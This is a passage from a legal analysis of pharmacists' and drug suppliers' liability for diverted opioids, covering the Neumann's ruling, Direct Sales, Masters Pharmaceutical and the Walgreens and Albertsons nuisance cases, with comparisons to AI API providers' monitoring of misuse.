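The ruling binds courts in three states. Hull and Palmer point to a conflict with the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In 2008 that court reviewed the DEA's *Medicine Shoppe-Jonesborough* decision and upheld the reason-to-know standard.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, has also sided with the DEA. Milgram cited two of its decisions. In a 2020 case about Zion Clinic Pharmacy, it held that a pharmacy fails in its responsibility if it does not take steps to resolve red flags and document them. In *Suntree Pharmacy* (2022), it repeated the reason-to-know standard. A pharmacist who overlooks an obvious flag could therefore violate section 1306.04(a) in Tennessee or Florida but not in Texas.

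However, the conflict is not firm, because the Sixth Circuit's decision and the two from the Eleventh are unpublished, so later panels of those courts do not have to follow them. Both courts could adopt Willett's reading without overruling a precedent. The DEA might also ask another court to defer to its interpretation of its own regulation, which courts sometimes do when a regulation is ambiguous. It did not ask the Fifth Circuit to do so, and Willett declined to consider it. In *Case Law*, a note for New York pharmacists, Williams and Burns (2026) think it unclear whether other circuits will find the Fifth Circuit's ruling persuasive.

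There has apparently been no rehearing. The DEA's list of regulatory documents from May 1 to October 9, 2026 includes no new decision on Neumann's and no proposal to rewrite section 1306.04(a). The DEA still brings cases against pharmacies. It published four decisions in such cases in the first nine days of October, including one on St. Michael's Pharmacy in Texas, where the Neumann's ruling applies. An automated summary listed under PolicyRisk's *Houston Pharmacy Shut Down by DEA for Ignoring Drug Abuse Warnings* (2025) attributes the St. Michael's case to unresolved warning signs, but does not indicate whether the DEA also proved the prescriptions invalid.

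Goodwin expects the ruling to help defendants in civil suits by the Justice Department too, including claims that pharmacies billed government health programs for improper prescriptions. In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million over allegations of this kind, according to *CVS to pay $315M after settlement in DOJ lawsuit over controlled prescriptions* (Gunn, 2026). A settlement does not test the legal standard, so it is not evidence that a court would have rejected a defense based on *Neumann's*.

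Some prescribers have started using the ruling. *Letter to pharmacist regarding 50 mile policies* (2026), from Accurate Clinic, a Louisiana pain clinic, cites it to pharmacists who turn away patients living more than 50 miles from the pharmacy. The clinic has an obvious interest in getting its prescriptions filled. The ruling only reduces the federal risk of filling a prescription and does not oblige a pharmacist to fill one.

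### One patient and three pharmacists

An invented case shows how much the three knowledge standards differ. A man named Hale drives 150 miles to a pharmacy and pays cash for 180 oxycodone tablets and a supply of alprazolam. His doctor sells prescriptions without examining anyone, so both prescriptions are invalid. Hale returns each month and is served by a different pharmacist each time.

Abbott fills the prescriptions even after hearing from the doctor's receptionist that the doctor never examines patients. Baker is almost sure that the doctor is corrupt. She opens the state's prescription database to look Hale up, then closes it because she would have to refuse him if it confirmed her suspicion. Cole, working alone on a busy evening, misses warning signs that a reasonable pharmacist would have noticed.

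| Standard | Abbott, who knew | Baker, who looked away | Cole, who missed the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Reason to know | Liable | Liable | Liable |

In Louisiana, Abbott has violated section 1306.04(a), Cole has not, and the court has left Baker's case open. Under the Sixth Circuit's 2008 decision, all three have violated it.

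In practice, an inspector would find the same flags and no notes in all three files, so Baker could claim to have been as busy as Cole. The reason-to-know standard avoids this problem because the inspector doesn't have to find out what anyone was thinking. Under the other standards, the DEA would need more evidence, such as a colleague who saw Baker close the database. The flags can still serve as evidence of knowledge, and a judge may not believe a pharmacist who claims to have missed a dozen of them. The choice of standard therefore matters less in extreme cases like the Florida stores than in mild ones like Neumann's.

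A company that sells API access could easily end up in Baker's position, for example if it suspected an account and decided not to review its requests. Courts consider similar questions about what a company knew when people sue online services over what users did.

Suppose that Hale's doctor did examine him, and that he has a painful spinal injury, no insurance and no specialist near home. The prescriptions are valid. Under the Fifth Circuit's reading, nobody has violated section 1306.04(a), not even Baker, who wrongly suspected a crime and avoided finding out. Under the *Holiday CVS* test, Baker and Cole have both violated it, because neither resolved the flags before dispensing.

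Harris Beach Murtha notes that the ruling does not change pharmacists' duties under state law. Even in Louisiana, the state board could discipline Cole for failing to review the invalid prescriptions properly, and if Hale died of an overdose, his family could sue for negligence.

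## Direct Sales and Masters: suppliers who saw suspicious orders

A pharmacist can talk to the patient and call the doctor, but the wholesalers that supply pharmacies don't meet patients or see prescriptions. They have to use their records of who their customers are and what each one orders to judge whether the drugs are leaving medical channels.

Like a drug wholesaler, an API provider that serves other businesses usually doesn't know the end users. But the provider can screen the text of each request, while a wholesaler's order form gives little more than a drug, a strength and a quantity. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Supreme Court considered what a supplier's sales figures can prove about its knowledge and intent. In *Masters* (2017), an appeals court considered a supplier whose own software had flagged suspicious orders.

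### Morphine by mail

The Direct Sales Company of Buffalo, New York, was a registered wholesaler that sold drugs by mail to pharmacists and doctors, mostly in small towns. Its customers included John Tate, a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. Prosecutors won convictions against both the company and Tate for conspiring to violate the Harrison Act, the 1914 narcotics law. The company appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld its conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in an opinion by Justice Wiley Rutledge.

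According to testimony, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year (a grain is about 65 milligrams). From November 1937 to January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets from the company, roughly 175 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. By late 1939 the shipments were enough for about 400 average doses a day, or one for every five people in town. Tate had started by ordering a range of medicines, but in the last two years he ordered almost nothing except morphine.

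In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics, the federal agency that then enforced the drug laws, also warned the company that doctors convicted of narcotics offenses were using it as a source. About 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were Direct Sales customers, though the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers who could sell narcotics to doctors. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets after an agent asked it to, but it kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at attractive discounts, when many competitors listed no more than 100 at a time.

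After that, Direct Sales never sent Tate more than 1,000 tablets on one order, but he could order as often as he liked. In 1939 he asked for 1,000 half-grain tablets and 100 quarter-grain tablets on the same form. The company sent the 1,000 and told him to order the other 100 separately. It attached a sticker printed in red suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000.

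The Harrison Act required a signed official form for every sale, and Tate had supplied the forms. Direct Sales argued that it had done its whole duty and that what Tate did with the drugs was not its concern. Rutledge answered that this view would protect even a wholesaler that agreed in writing to supply a doctor's illegal trade. It also did not matter that nobody from the company had met Tate, because a long course of dealing by mail could amount to an agreement.

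Conspiracy requires intent as well as knowledge. Rutledge inferred the company's knowledge from the size, frequency and duration of its sales to Tate. He inferred its intent from how it had encouraged those sales and from its "stake in the venture," meaning profits it knew could come only from Tate's illegal business.

### Sugar and morphine

Direct Sales relied on a recent case in which the suppliers had won. Stone (1940), in *United States v. Falcone*, considered five sellers of sugar, yeast and cans, some of which had reached illegal stills around Utica, New York. There was some evidence that the sellers knew about the stills. One had refused credit to a distiller because "your business is too risky." Stone held that selling supplies to a distiller does not make the seller part of a conspiracy that the seller knows nothing about. The Court did not decide whether the sales alone showed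 an agreement between seller and buyer, because the government had conceded that they did not.

Rutledge read *Falcone* narrowly, but he also thought the goods mattered, because anyone could buy sugar while the law restricted every sale of morphine. Large orders, sudden increases and hard selling may be innocent, or at most suspicious, when the goods are ordinary, but they can be conclusive evidence that the seller knows of the buyer's illegal purpose when the goods are restricted drugs. Medical need limits the legal market for morphine, so a half-price offer mostly creates illegal demand.

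In a footnote, he also said that occasional sales by an indifferent seller may fall short of conspiracy, and that there may even be "fairly broad latitude" for a seller who keeps supplying a customer despite strong suspicion or knowledge but does nothing to encourage the purchases. A wholesaler that had filled Tate's orders without the discounts and stickers might therefore have escaped conviction.

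Most API use is more like buying sugar than buying morphine. If a study app's traffic triples in a month, the app has most likely become popular. Witnesses could say how much morphine a doctor needed, but nobody can say how many requests an average API customer needs, so volume alone proves little about what a provider knows. The content of requests can prove more, for instance if an account that used to send varied requests now asks almost only about one toxic compound.

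### The duty to run a monitoring system

Under the modern rule, 21 C.F.R. 1301.74(b), a supplier must "design and operate a system" that identifies suspicious orders, and must report those orders to the DEA, regardless of the supplier's intent. Suspicious orders include orders of unusual size, orders that deviate substantially from a normal pattern, and orders of unusual frequency. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Pillard (2017) called this duty "relatively modest." A supplier only has to provide basic information, which investigators can combine with reports from other suppliers.

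The DEA added a duty in a 2007 decision against another supplier, Southwood Pharmaceuticals. After reporting a suspicious order, a supplier must either decline to ship it or investigate, and it may ship only if it determines that diversion is unlikely.

Masters Pharmaceutical sold medicines to pharmacies across the country. In 2008 the DEA accused it of failing to report suspicious orders for the opioid hydrocodone from illegal internet pharmacies. Masters settled in April 2009, paying $500,000 and promising to build a system to detect and report suspicious orders.

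The system combined a computer program with a written protocol for staff. For each controlled drug, the program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six months. If that limit was 6,000 oxycodone tablets and the pharmacy's orders over 30 days reached 6,500, the program held the latest order for review. It also held an order if the pharmacy was ordering more often than in any of those months, or if the timing did not fit its usual pattern.

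Masters based each pharmacy's limit on that pharmacy's own order history, so a pharmacy that had always ordered far too much could continue without triggering a hold. If staff shipped a held order in full, the larger total could also become the new limit. Masters chose this method itself, whereas later settlements imposed order thresholds on the largest distributors.

The protocol was more demanding and required staff to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation, write it down and verify it independently. They also had to obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and examine its whole file, including notes from any visits. Visitors looked for warning signs such as a line of customers at an odd hour or several cars with out-of-state plates. If all of this was consistent with a legitimate business, staff could ship the order. Otherwise they had to refuse it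 and report it to the DEA.

### What the staff did with held orders

The DEA searched Masters' files on its Florida customers and found hundreds of held orders that staff had neither reported nor properly investigated. Employees deleted some orders and filled others after reducing them to look normal. This may have limited how much oxycodone the pharmacies received, but it hid how much they had tried to buy. Pillard pointed out that such attempts are strong evidence of an illegal operation, which is why the DEA wants them reported.

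Employees released other orders unchanged, often with no record of a call to the pharmacy. Masters had told the DEA that it permanently kept documentation on every held order, so the agency took a missing record as evidence that nobody had called. The DEA reasoned similarly about pharmacists' missing notes in *Gulf Med*.

When employees did ask for an explanation, they tended to accept it.

| Pharmacy | Explanation in Masters' file | What Masters did not find out |
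|---|---|---|
| City View | It served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center | The names of the homes or how many residents they had |
| Superior | It filled prescriptions for a juvenile in-patient facility | The type of treatment, the number of patients, or whether they would need strong oxycodone |
| Medical Plaza | It was in a building with 60 doctors | The doctors' specialties, or whether they would prescribe such drugs |

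Some of the written explanations were false. Employees wrote that orders were within the program's limit when the program had held them for exceeding it, and that orders matched the pharmacy's dispensing report when there was no current report on file. Often they noted that they were filling an order "with reservation," which showed that they had doubts they had not reported. Masters' chief compliance officer testified that staff had investigated every held order, but the DEA did not believe her.

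### Why the court upheld the revocation

The administrative law judge had mostly sided with Masters. In her view, a supplier had to report an order only after finding that diversion was likely, and by that standard Masters had failed just once. The acting head of the DEA rejected this view and revoked Masters' registration in a decision published in September 2015. He reasoned that a suspicion requires much less evidence than a finding that something is likely.

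On appeal, Masters argued that its program deliberately held many harmless orders, and that an order became suspicious only when an employee had reviewed it and said so. Pillard replied that the program held orders for unusual size, frequency or pattern, which is how the regulation describes suspicious orders. A held order was therefore suspicious until somebody dispelled the suspicion. If Masters was right about the program, its position was even worse, because its system for identifying suspicious orders would then have depended on reviews that employees routinely skipped.

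Pillard relied partly on deference to the DEA's reading of its own regulation. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in 2019, but her conclusion also follows from the ordinary meaning of "unusual."

Masters also objected that the DEA had considered facts other than the size, pattern and frequency of orders. Controlled substances made up 60% to 80% of medication sales at one customer, Tru-Valu Drugs, and patients at another, The Drug Shoppe, paid cash for 85% of their controlled prescriptions. Pillard held that the word "include" in the regulation introduces examples, not a complete list. Otherwise, a supplier that knew a customer was diverting drugs would have nothing to report as long as the orders stayed a normal size. Her reading also covers a pharmacy whose orders have always been too large.

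Masters's complaint about fair notice was more sympathetic. In the 2009 settlement, the DEA had promised to review the company's new system and to give written notice if the review was unsatisfactory. It reviewed the system that August, when it was only days old, and never sent a notice, which Masters said it had taken as approval. But an investigator had said only that the policies could work "if properly implemented," and a warning about the written policies would not have helped when Masters's staff did not follow them.

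The court upheld the revocation because Masters had failed to report orders, not because it had shipped them, so it did not decide whether the DEA could lawfully require suppliers to investigate before shipping. Pillard explained that under the DEA's approach, a supplier that reports a suspicious order and refuses to fill it does not have to investigate, while a supplier that wants to ship the order must investigate properly and dispel every red flag. Refusing takes less work, so suppliers have a reason to turn down doubtful orders even when the pharmacy's patients need the drugs.

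### Flags that nobody follows up

An automated flag that nobody follows up becomes evidence against the company that raised it. Masters could hardly say that the orders looked normal when its own program had flagged them. The DEA could compare the list of held orders with the reports it had received and the notes in the files, so it did not have to prove what any employee was thinking. An API provider whose filters flag an account creates a similar record if it keeps its logs.

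The rule requires every supplier to design and operate a system for identifying suspicious orders, so having none is itself a violation. Without that requirement, a wholesaler might seem better off with no system, since it could ship the same tablets as Masters and leave no record of holds, edits or reservations. A lax system doesn't protect a supplier either, because an order of unusual size is suspicious whether or not the supplier's software catches it.

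The DEA can also check independently, because manufacturers and distributors must report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs to a separate federal database. A supplier can't hide those sales by turning off its own software. A rule that penalized API providers for ignoring flags but didn't require them to monitor would give them a reason to monitor less. No regulator keeps a separate record of API requests, so it would be harder to discover that a provider had set its filters to catch very little.

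### What happened to the reports

A wholesaler sees only its own sales, and a pharmacy it refuses can order from another. The DEA was supposed to address this by combining wholesalers' reports of suspicious orders. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) that the agency had not done so.

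In 2008 the DEA created a database for suspicious-order reports. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report, but the database contained reports from only eight of them. All eight had previously broken DEA rules and signed agreements that required them to report to headquarters. The other companies sent their reports to the DEA's local field divisions, as the regulation required, and the agency had no way to add them to the database.

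Headquarters said the field divisions kept the reports, but when the inspectors asked at several sites, staff did not know they were supposed to keep them and could not find them. Field staff could not access the database until 2017, and one manager called it a "joke." The regulation also did not require companies to explain why an order was suspicious, so each could apply its own standard.

Someone may have read the missing reports when they arrived, and a local investigator may have acted on some of them. But the DEA could not have used them to find a pharmacy that was ordering from several suppliers at once. Although the DEA made poor use of suspicious-order reports to find diversion, they had some use as evidence against suppliers. The Inspector General's office noted that most major cases against manufacturers and distributors relied heavily on the reports or on their absence. Masters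 lost its registration in these years for withholding reports, although the DEA might well have lost them if Masters had sent them.

Refusing an order did not depend on the DEA in the same way, because a supplier that refuses to ship keeps its own tablets out of the pharmacy. This protection is limited if other suppliers never learn of the refusal.

Congress responded with the SUPPORT Act of 2018, a broad law on the opioid crisis. It defined suspicious orders in statute and gave the DEA a year to set up a central database for reports of them. The DEA told the Inspector General's office that it was working to meet the October 23, 2019 deadline and agreed that all reports should go to headquarters.

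The DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances*, a rule proposed in November 2020, would require every report to go to the central database. It would also write into the regulations a choice much like the one Pillard described. A supplier that received an order under suspicious circumstances could report it immediately or investigate it. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *DEA invites comment on suspicious orders monitoring system proposed rule*, the supplier would have to report the order if the investigation did not dispel the suspicion. It would also have to keep its records for at least two years.

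Gilbert and Palmer (2020) wrote in *No Longer "Waiting for Godot," Godot has arrived* that the proposal followed more than a decade of industry requests for clearer rules. Both had represented Masters, so they were hardly neutral, but the inspectors had also recommended a precise definition of a suspicious order.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The DEA reopened the comment period in February 2021, and there is no sign that it has since issued a final rule or withdrawn the proposal. The DEA's notices from mid-October 2026 include proposed rules on other subjects but nothing on suspicious orders, although a few weeks of notices are weak evidence.

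The government has continued to enforce the duty to report. *Prescribing Red Flags and Suspicious Controlled Substance Orders* (Houck, 2023) describes a court-approved settlement that required Drogueria Betances, a distributor in Puerto Rico, to pay $12 million over alleged failures to report suspicious orders and other violations. Large companies have faced similar accusations. According to Law360's *Albertsons Didn't Flag Suspicious Opioid Orders, Judge Hears*, a vice president of the Albertsons chain testified in Washington State's lawsuit against the company that it had not reported its pharmacies' unusual opioid orders, despite explicit instructions from the DEA.

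## Walgreens and Albertsons: patterns in a company's own records

Masters saw its customers' orders but not the prescriptions behind them. A pharmacist mostly sees the prescriptions that arrive during a shift at one store. A national pharmacy chain keeps records of every prescription its stores fill, and until 2014 Walgreens also supplied many of its own pharmacies with opioids. Walgreens' head office could look for patterns that no single pharmacist could see.

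Courts in San Francisco and Seattle have considered what a chain must do with such records. Both cases involved public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something a whole community shares, such as public health or the use of the streets. A government can sue anyone whose conduct contributed to the nuisance and usually asks for money to reduce the harm, for example by paying for addiction treatment.

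### Red flags on half of all opioid prescriptions

San Francisco sued dozens of companies over the opioid crisis. Four remained when the trial began in April 2022, and three settled before it ended, leaving only Walgreens, the city's largest pharmacy chain. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case without a jury and held Walgreens liable that August. He gave his reasons in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Regarding Walgreens* (2022).

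Carmen Catizone, a pharmacist who testified for the city, listed fourteen red flags that a computer can find in dispensing records. Two were trips of more than 25 miles, one to the pharmacy and the other to the doctor, and another was payment in cash. Some flags depended on more than one prescription, such as an opioid and a sedative dispensed within 30 days of each other, or four patients who received the same opioid on the same day from one doctor.

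Craig McCann, another of the city's experts, applied these flags to the 2,478,103 opioid prescriptions that Walgreens filled in San Francisco from 2006 to 2020, and first counted 1,428,393 with at least one flag. Walgreens' expert, Robert Brunner, found that when a patient filled overlapping prescriptions at two pharmacies, McCann had counted both, although only the second is suspicious. Brunner put the excess at 437,786 prescriptions. McCann replied that 260,700 of those had another flag, and Breyer accepted a corrected total of 1,251,307, about half of all the opioid prescriptions.

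When a screen flags half of all prescriptions, a flag is only weak evidence that a prescription is invalid. Walgreens made this point with the records of three respected doctors employed by the city, who had written 6,534 of the flagged prescriptions. One of them, Claire Horton, treated high-risk patients and said it would not surprise her if pharmacists reviewed most of her prescriptions. She had also reconsidered some prescriptions after talking to pharmacists. Breyer concluded that the flags had worked properly, because their purpose is to make a pharmacist check. This is a good answer to Walgreens if the duty is to ask questions, but it doesn't show how many of the 1.25 million prescriptions a proper check would have stopped.

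The evidence about some of the doctors was better. Walgreens stores in the Bay Area filled 161,696 opioid prescriptions from 31 prescribers who later faced discipline over their prescribing. In San Francisco, these prescribers accounted for 7.8% of the opioids Walgreens dispensed, measured by strength. Some of their prescriptions were probably valid, and other doctors probably wrote invalid ones, so 7.8% is only a rough estimate of the illegitimate share.

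### Checks that left no record

The city's expert, Elizabeth Park, read the files for 2,265 flagged prescriptions from twelve San Francisco stores to find out whether pharmacists had resolved the flags. She found evidence of an appropriate effort in fewer than 5%. The computer field where Walgreens expected pharmacists to write about red flags was blank for 89% of the prescriptions. The field for comments about the patient was filled in for 319 cases, but 266 of those contained only an email address.

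Park's sample was smaller than the court had intended because Walgreens, which a magistrate judge had ordered to produce the files for 5,000 prescriptions, could not reasonably locate them all. The missing files may have differed from the ones she read, but the company's own records were consistent with her findings. From 2013, Walgreens required a paper checklist before a pharmacist dispensed oxycodone, methadone or hydromorphone. By 2020, the twelve stores had dispensed 82,507 prescriptions for these drugs but had checklists for only 32,566. When Walgreens audited 2,407 stores nationwide in 2015, about 60% passed the test for completed checklists.

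The list of drugs was also short. It omitted hydrocodone, which made up 49% of Walgreens' opioid prescriptions in San Francisco and which the DEA had named as one of the most commonly abused prescription drugs. Tasha Polster, who led the company's controlled-drug compliance team, testified that including it would have meant more forms for pharmacists to fill out. Breyer found that labor costs had also influenced the decision to leave it out.

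Polster argued that a blank field meant the pharmacist had seen nothing worth resolving. Breyer gave this no weight, partly because Polster had not worked as a pharmacist since 2003. In the *Neumann's* case, the DEA had similarly treated missing notes as evidence that red flags went unresolved, with little other evidence to rely on. The inference had more support in San Francisco. Walgreens' policy called documentation "imperative," and several of its pharmacists testified that they had filled opioid prescriptions they should have refused. One, Jeremy Gerspacher, said that soon after he filled one prescription, someone was selling the drugs in the parking lot.

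Park gave no opinion on whether any prescription she read was medically legitimate. Her review is strong evidence that Walgreens did not make its pharmacists document their checks, and reasonable evidence that they often did not check.

### Information that did not reach the counter

Walgreens had much of the information its pharmacists needed, but it kept that information where they could not easily use it.

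| Information | Where Walgreens kept it | What the pharmacist had |
|---|---|---|
| How a doctor's prescribing compared with that of other doctors | Head-office data and, from 2014, a portal for supervisors and district managers | Memory, or a private list on a sticky note |
| Earlier checks on the same patient | Until 2019, paper checklists in the filing cabinet of the store that made them, sorted by prescription number | A search through the cabinet, or a call to the other store |
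| Another store's refusal to fill a prescription | A comment field of 320 characters | Whatever was left after staff deleted older comments to make room |
| Colleagues' warnings about a doctor | The doctor's profile in the pharmacy computer system | Neutral notes, because the company had removed remarks such as "Candy Doc" |

Walgreens instructed pharmacists in its policy to consider, for example, whether a doctor commonly prescribed narcotics to people aged 18 to 35. A pharmacist can't tell this from one prescription, and the computer system had no tool for checking it. One manager testified that Walgreens withheld the portal from pharmacists because its data might "cloud" their decisions. Polster thought pharmacists would notice a doctor whose prescriptions kept arriving, but she conceded that they could not easily see what their colleagues had filled, even in the same store. Every year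 she had asked for electronic checklists, and Walgreens' president had repeatedly refused to pay for them.

Guido Gores, a San Francisco doctor, was the city's second-highest prescriber of opioids, and 82% of his prescriptions at Walgreens had at least one red flag. In April 2019 one Walgreens pharmacy began refusing all his prescriptions for controlled drugs. Ronda Lowe, the district manager for that store and others in the city, did not warn the others. By June 2020, when the available data ends, the other stores had dispensed another 86,904 opioid pills on his prescriptions. Lowe agreed at trial that an email telling them to stop would have prevented this. Gores gave up his medical license in 2021.

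Walmart and Rite Aid blocked prescriptions from some suspicious doctors across all their stores. Walgreens tested a similar program and dropped it, saying it would intrude on pharmacists' professional judgment. When a regional director asked about a doctor whom three other chains had blocked, the compliance team found that Walgreens had filled 4,134 of the doctor's opioid prescriptions in 90 days. The team told stores to keep judging the doctor's prescriptions case by case. The company's argument against blocking has some force, since a block also stops the doctor's genuine patients, but it doesn't justify withholding the data from pharmacists, who would still make the decision after seeing a doctor's record.

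Walgreens also acted as its own wholesaler. Its California distribution center used a formula to flag unusually large orders from stores, but shipped them without investigating. The company's internal auditors reported this in 2008 and found the practice unchanged three years later.

### Speed and staffing

Each prescription at Walgreens had a "promised time" when the pharmacist was supposed to have it ready. Meeting these times counted toward a pharmacist's annual review and bonus. In 2013 Walgreens removed controlled drugs from the bonus calculation under an agreement with the DEA, but the staff still had to fill them along with all the other prescriptions. Most San Francisco stores had two full-time pharmacists and a third who moved between stores to cover a day from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m.

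Victor Lo, a pharmacist who worked in the Bayview neighborhood for eleven years, asked his district manager for more staff. He testified that she told him the store would qualify for extra hours if it filled another 25 or 50 prescriptions a day. Another pharmacist, Rebecca Gayle, said she skipped nearly all her breaks for years and sometimes cut corners on flagged opioid prescriptions. Walgreens' training module on dispensing controlled drugs took ten minutes, a quarter as long as its training on gift cards.

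Pharmacists who refused prescriptions could also be penalized, because customers complained and Walgreens counted complaints against its staff. Christy Mathews Porter, who worked in Redding, lost a pay raise because of poor customer reviews, which she blamed on her refusals. In 2015 Walgreens fired Golnaz Kamali, a pharmacist in Southern California, two weeks after she reported that stores were filling illegitimate prescriptions. She sued, and the company paid her $437,500 to settle.

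Few pharmacists testified, and some were unhappy when they left the company. But internal documents confirmed much of what they described. In 2013 Polster wrote that pharmacists were hearing that their doubts about prescriptions did not excuse them from their targets. A 2019 company report recorded pharmacists' view that they could not both meet promised times and follow proper procedure with existing staff.

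### From missing checks to a citywide harm

Under California law, the city had to prove that Walgreens acted unreasonably and knew of the hazard, and that its conduct was a substantial factor in the nuisance.

Breyer applied the three-part *Holiday CVS* test and found the conduct unreasonable because it violated section 1306.04(a). He also found that Walgreens had broken the rule on suspicious orders, but he did not base liability on that. The company had shipped opioids only to its own pharmacies, so any diversion happened at the pharmacy counter.

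To decide whether Walgreens knew of the danger, Breyer relied on *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California lead paint case that requires proof that a company "must have known" of the danger, not just that it should have known. The DEA wrote to Walgreens about prescription drug abuse in 2006 and brought cases against its pharmacies in 2009 and 2012, and executives circulated presentations on the subject. Polster testified that she had read only 13 pages of a 349-page agreement in which the DEA set out the company's earlier violations. This evidence showed that Walgreens knew what happens when pharmacies do not check prescriptions. The city did not have to prove that any pharmacist knew a particular prescription was invalid.

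The evidence of causation was the least direct part of the case. California law requires only that a company's contribution be more than "negligible or theoretical." Breyer inferred that a significant volume of invalid prescriptions had passed through Walgreens and made the crisis worse. He based this on the number of flagged prescriptions, the lack of checks, the disciplined doctors, and research showing that many people who misuse opioids get them from physicians. He did not estimate how many pills people had diverted or how many overdoses resulted. He left the question of how much of the harm Walgreens had to remedy for a second trial.

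Walgreens strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesman said that the company had never made or marketed opioids and called the city's theory an unprecedented expansion of public nuisance law, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules Walgreens Contributed to San Francisco’s Opioid Crisis* (2022). Eslinger (2022) reported in *Calif.'s Broad Nuisance Law Key To Walgreens Opioid Liability* that lawyers thought California's unusually broad law had helped the city and that other states might not follow.

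Walgreens settled with San Francisco for $230 million in May 2023, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Albertsons Settles National Opioid Claims for $774 Million*, so no appeals court reviewed Breyer's reasoning. Part of that reasoning is now easier to attack because another chain could cite *Neumann's*, though it does not bind courts in California, to argue that filling a prescription with unresolved flags does not violate section 1306.04(a) unless the pharmacist knew the prescription was invalid. The city could have fallen back on a separate definition of unreasonable conduct, which requires the harm to outweigh the conduct's social value, but Breyer did not rely on it.

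### Albertsons and the question of cause

The Washington State Attorney General's Office sued three pharmacy chains in December 2022. Kroger settled. Albertsons, which also owns Safeway, went to trial without a jury in July 2026 before Judge Janet Helson of King County Superior Court. On November 5 she ordered the company to pay $900 million, which the attorney general believes is the largest verdict in the state's history.

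OPB's *Albertsons must pay $900M for role in Washington opioid crisis, judge rules* (2026) reports the state's main figures. Albertsons dispensed 641 million opioid pills in Washington between 2006 and 2022, a total that includes pills patients needed for pain. The state also said that Albertsons filled a prescription more than 6.5 million times without showing that a pharmacist had confirmed its medical purpose. This figure is more relevant to the pharmacists' duty, but like Park's review in San Francisco, it measures missing records rather than invalid prescriptions.

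The individual examples are harder to explain. One customer in the city of Kent received more than 5,000 opioid pills in a month. At another store, a single family doctor accounted for 60% of the oxycodone dispensed. A pharmacist might notice that this doctor's name came up often, but calculating the percentage requires adding up the store's sales, which Albertsons could have done at any time.

The state also said that Albertsons sometimes did not let its pharmacists refuse prescriptions from suspected pill-mill doctors. Walgreens had left that decision to the pharmacist. Albertsons pharmacists who could not refuse still had the corresponding responsibility, but no power to act on it. According to Law360's *Albertsons Pharmacy Work Was 'House Of Cards,' Judge Told*, the court also heard that pharmacists had repeatedly warned supervisors that heavy workloads and thin staffing made it hard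 to review prescriptions.

Albertsons' lawyers argued that doctors were responsible, because they had prescribed opioids more aggressively to treat pain. This defense explains the 641 million pills much better than it explains the customer in Kent. If doctors wrote most of the prescriptions in good faith, they would mostly have confirmed them when called, and patients would have received the same pills. In the San Francisco case, former DEA official Joe Rannazzisi estimated that 99.5% of prescribers were not overprescribing. Breyer gave his evidence only moderate weight because no study supported it. Even if the estimate is right, a very small number of doctors can write a large share of the suspicious prescriptions, as the 31 in the Bay Area did.

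In late August, while considering Albertsons' request to dismiss the case mid-trial, Helson told the state's lawyers that they might have proved the company's monitoring inadequate. Law360's *'So What?'* reported that she remained skeptical that this had caused the overdose crisis. Later that week she let the case continue, a ruling that did not require her to accept the state's view of causation. By November she had accepted enough of it to hold that Albertsons had helped fuel the crisis.

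The size of the award suggests that Helson did not blame Albertsons for all of the harm. An expert at the trial estimated that addressing the harm from prescription opioid abuse in Washington would cost $44.4 billion. The state asked for $2.2 billion, according to Law360's *Albertsons Owes $2.2B For Opioids, Wash. Says As Trial Ends*. Helson awarded 41% of that, or about 2% of the expert's total. A judge can reduce an award for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence of how she divided responsibility.

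Her main finding about the company's conduct was that the chains had regularly failed to follow their own policies meant to ensure that prescriptions were legitimate, according to Law360's *Albertsons, Safeway Owe Wash. $900M Over Opioid Diversion*. Walgreens' own policies had also been used against it. When its expert, Kathleen Besinque, called Catizone's 25-mile threshold arbitrary, the city's lawyers showed her that Walgreens itself had treated 30 miles as a red flag.

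Holding a company to its own policy avoids much of the argument about fair notice, because the company wrote the standard. But a company might respond by writing a vaguer policy. Drug law limits this somewhat, since the DEA can demand detailed procedures in a settlement, as it did with Walgreens. An AI provider is freer to rewrite its usage rules. If courts relied only on a provider's published policy, the provider could lower its legal risk by promising less.

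Albertsons said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal. It had already agreed in principle in April to pay up to $773.8 million to other states and their local governments, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Announces $773 Million Agreement in Principle with Albertsons* (2026). Washington declined to join that agreement and has won more on its own, though an appeal could change that.

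### The Ohio judgment that did not survive

A similar judgment in Ohio did not stand. In November 2021 a federal jury in Cleveland found that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had contributed to a public nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties by failing to control the supply of opioids from their pharmacies. In August 2022, a week after Breyer's ruling, the trial judge ordered the three companies to pay the counties about $650 million over fifteen years.

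The chains appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law allowed such a claim. In December 2024 the Ohio court answered that it did not, because the state's product liability statute had abolished common-law nuisance claims based on the sale of a product. The counties argued that the statute covered only claims for compensation, while they wanted money to abate a continuing harm. The court rejected that distinction, and its answer undid the judgment.

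The Ohio Supreme Court considered only whether the counties could bring this kind of claim, not whether the pharmacies had checked their prescriptions properly, so the jury's view of the evidence did not affect the outcome. Walgreens lost in San Francisco and ultimately won in Ohio over broadly similar conduct because California and Ohio had different nuisance laws.

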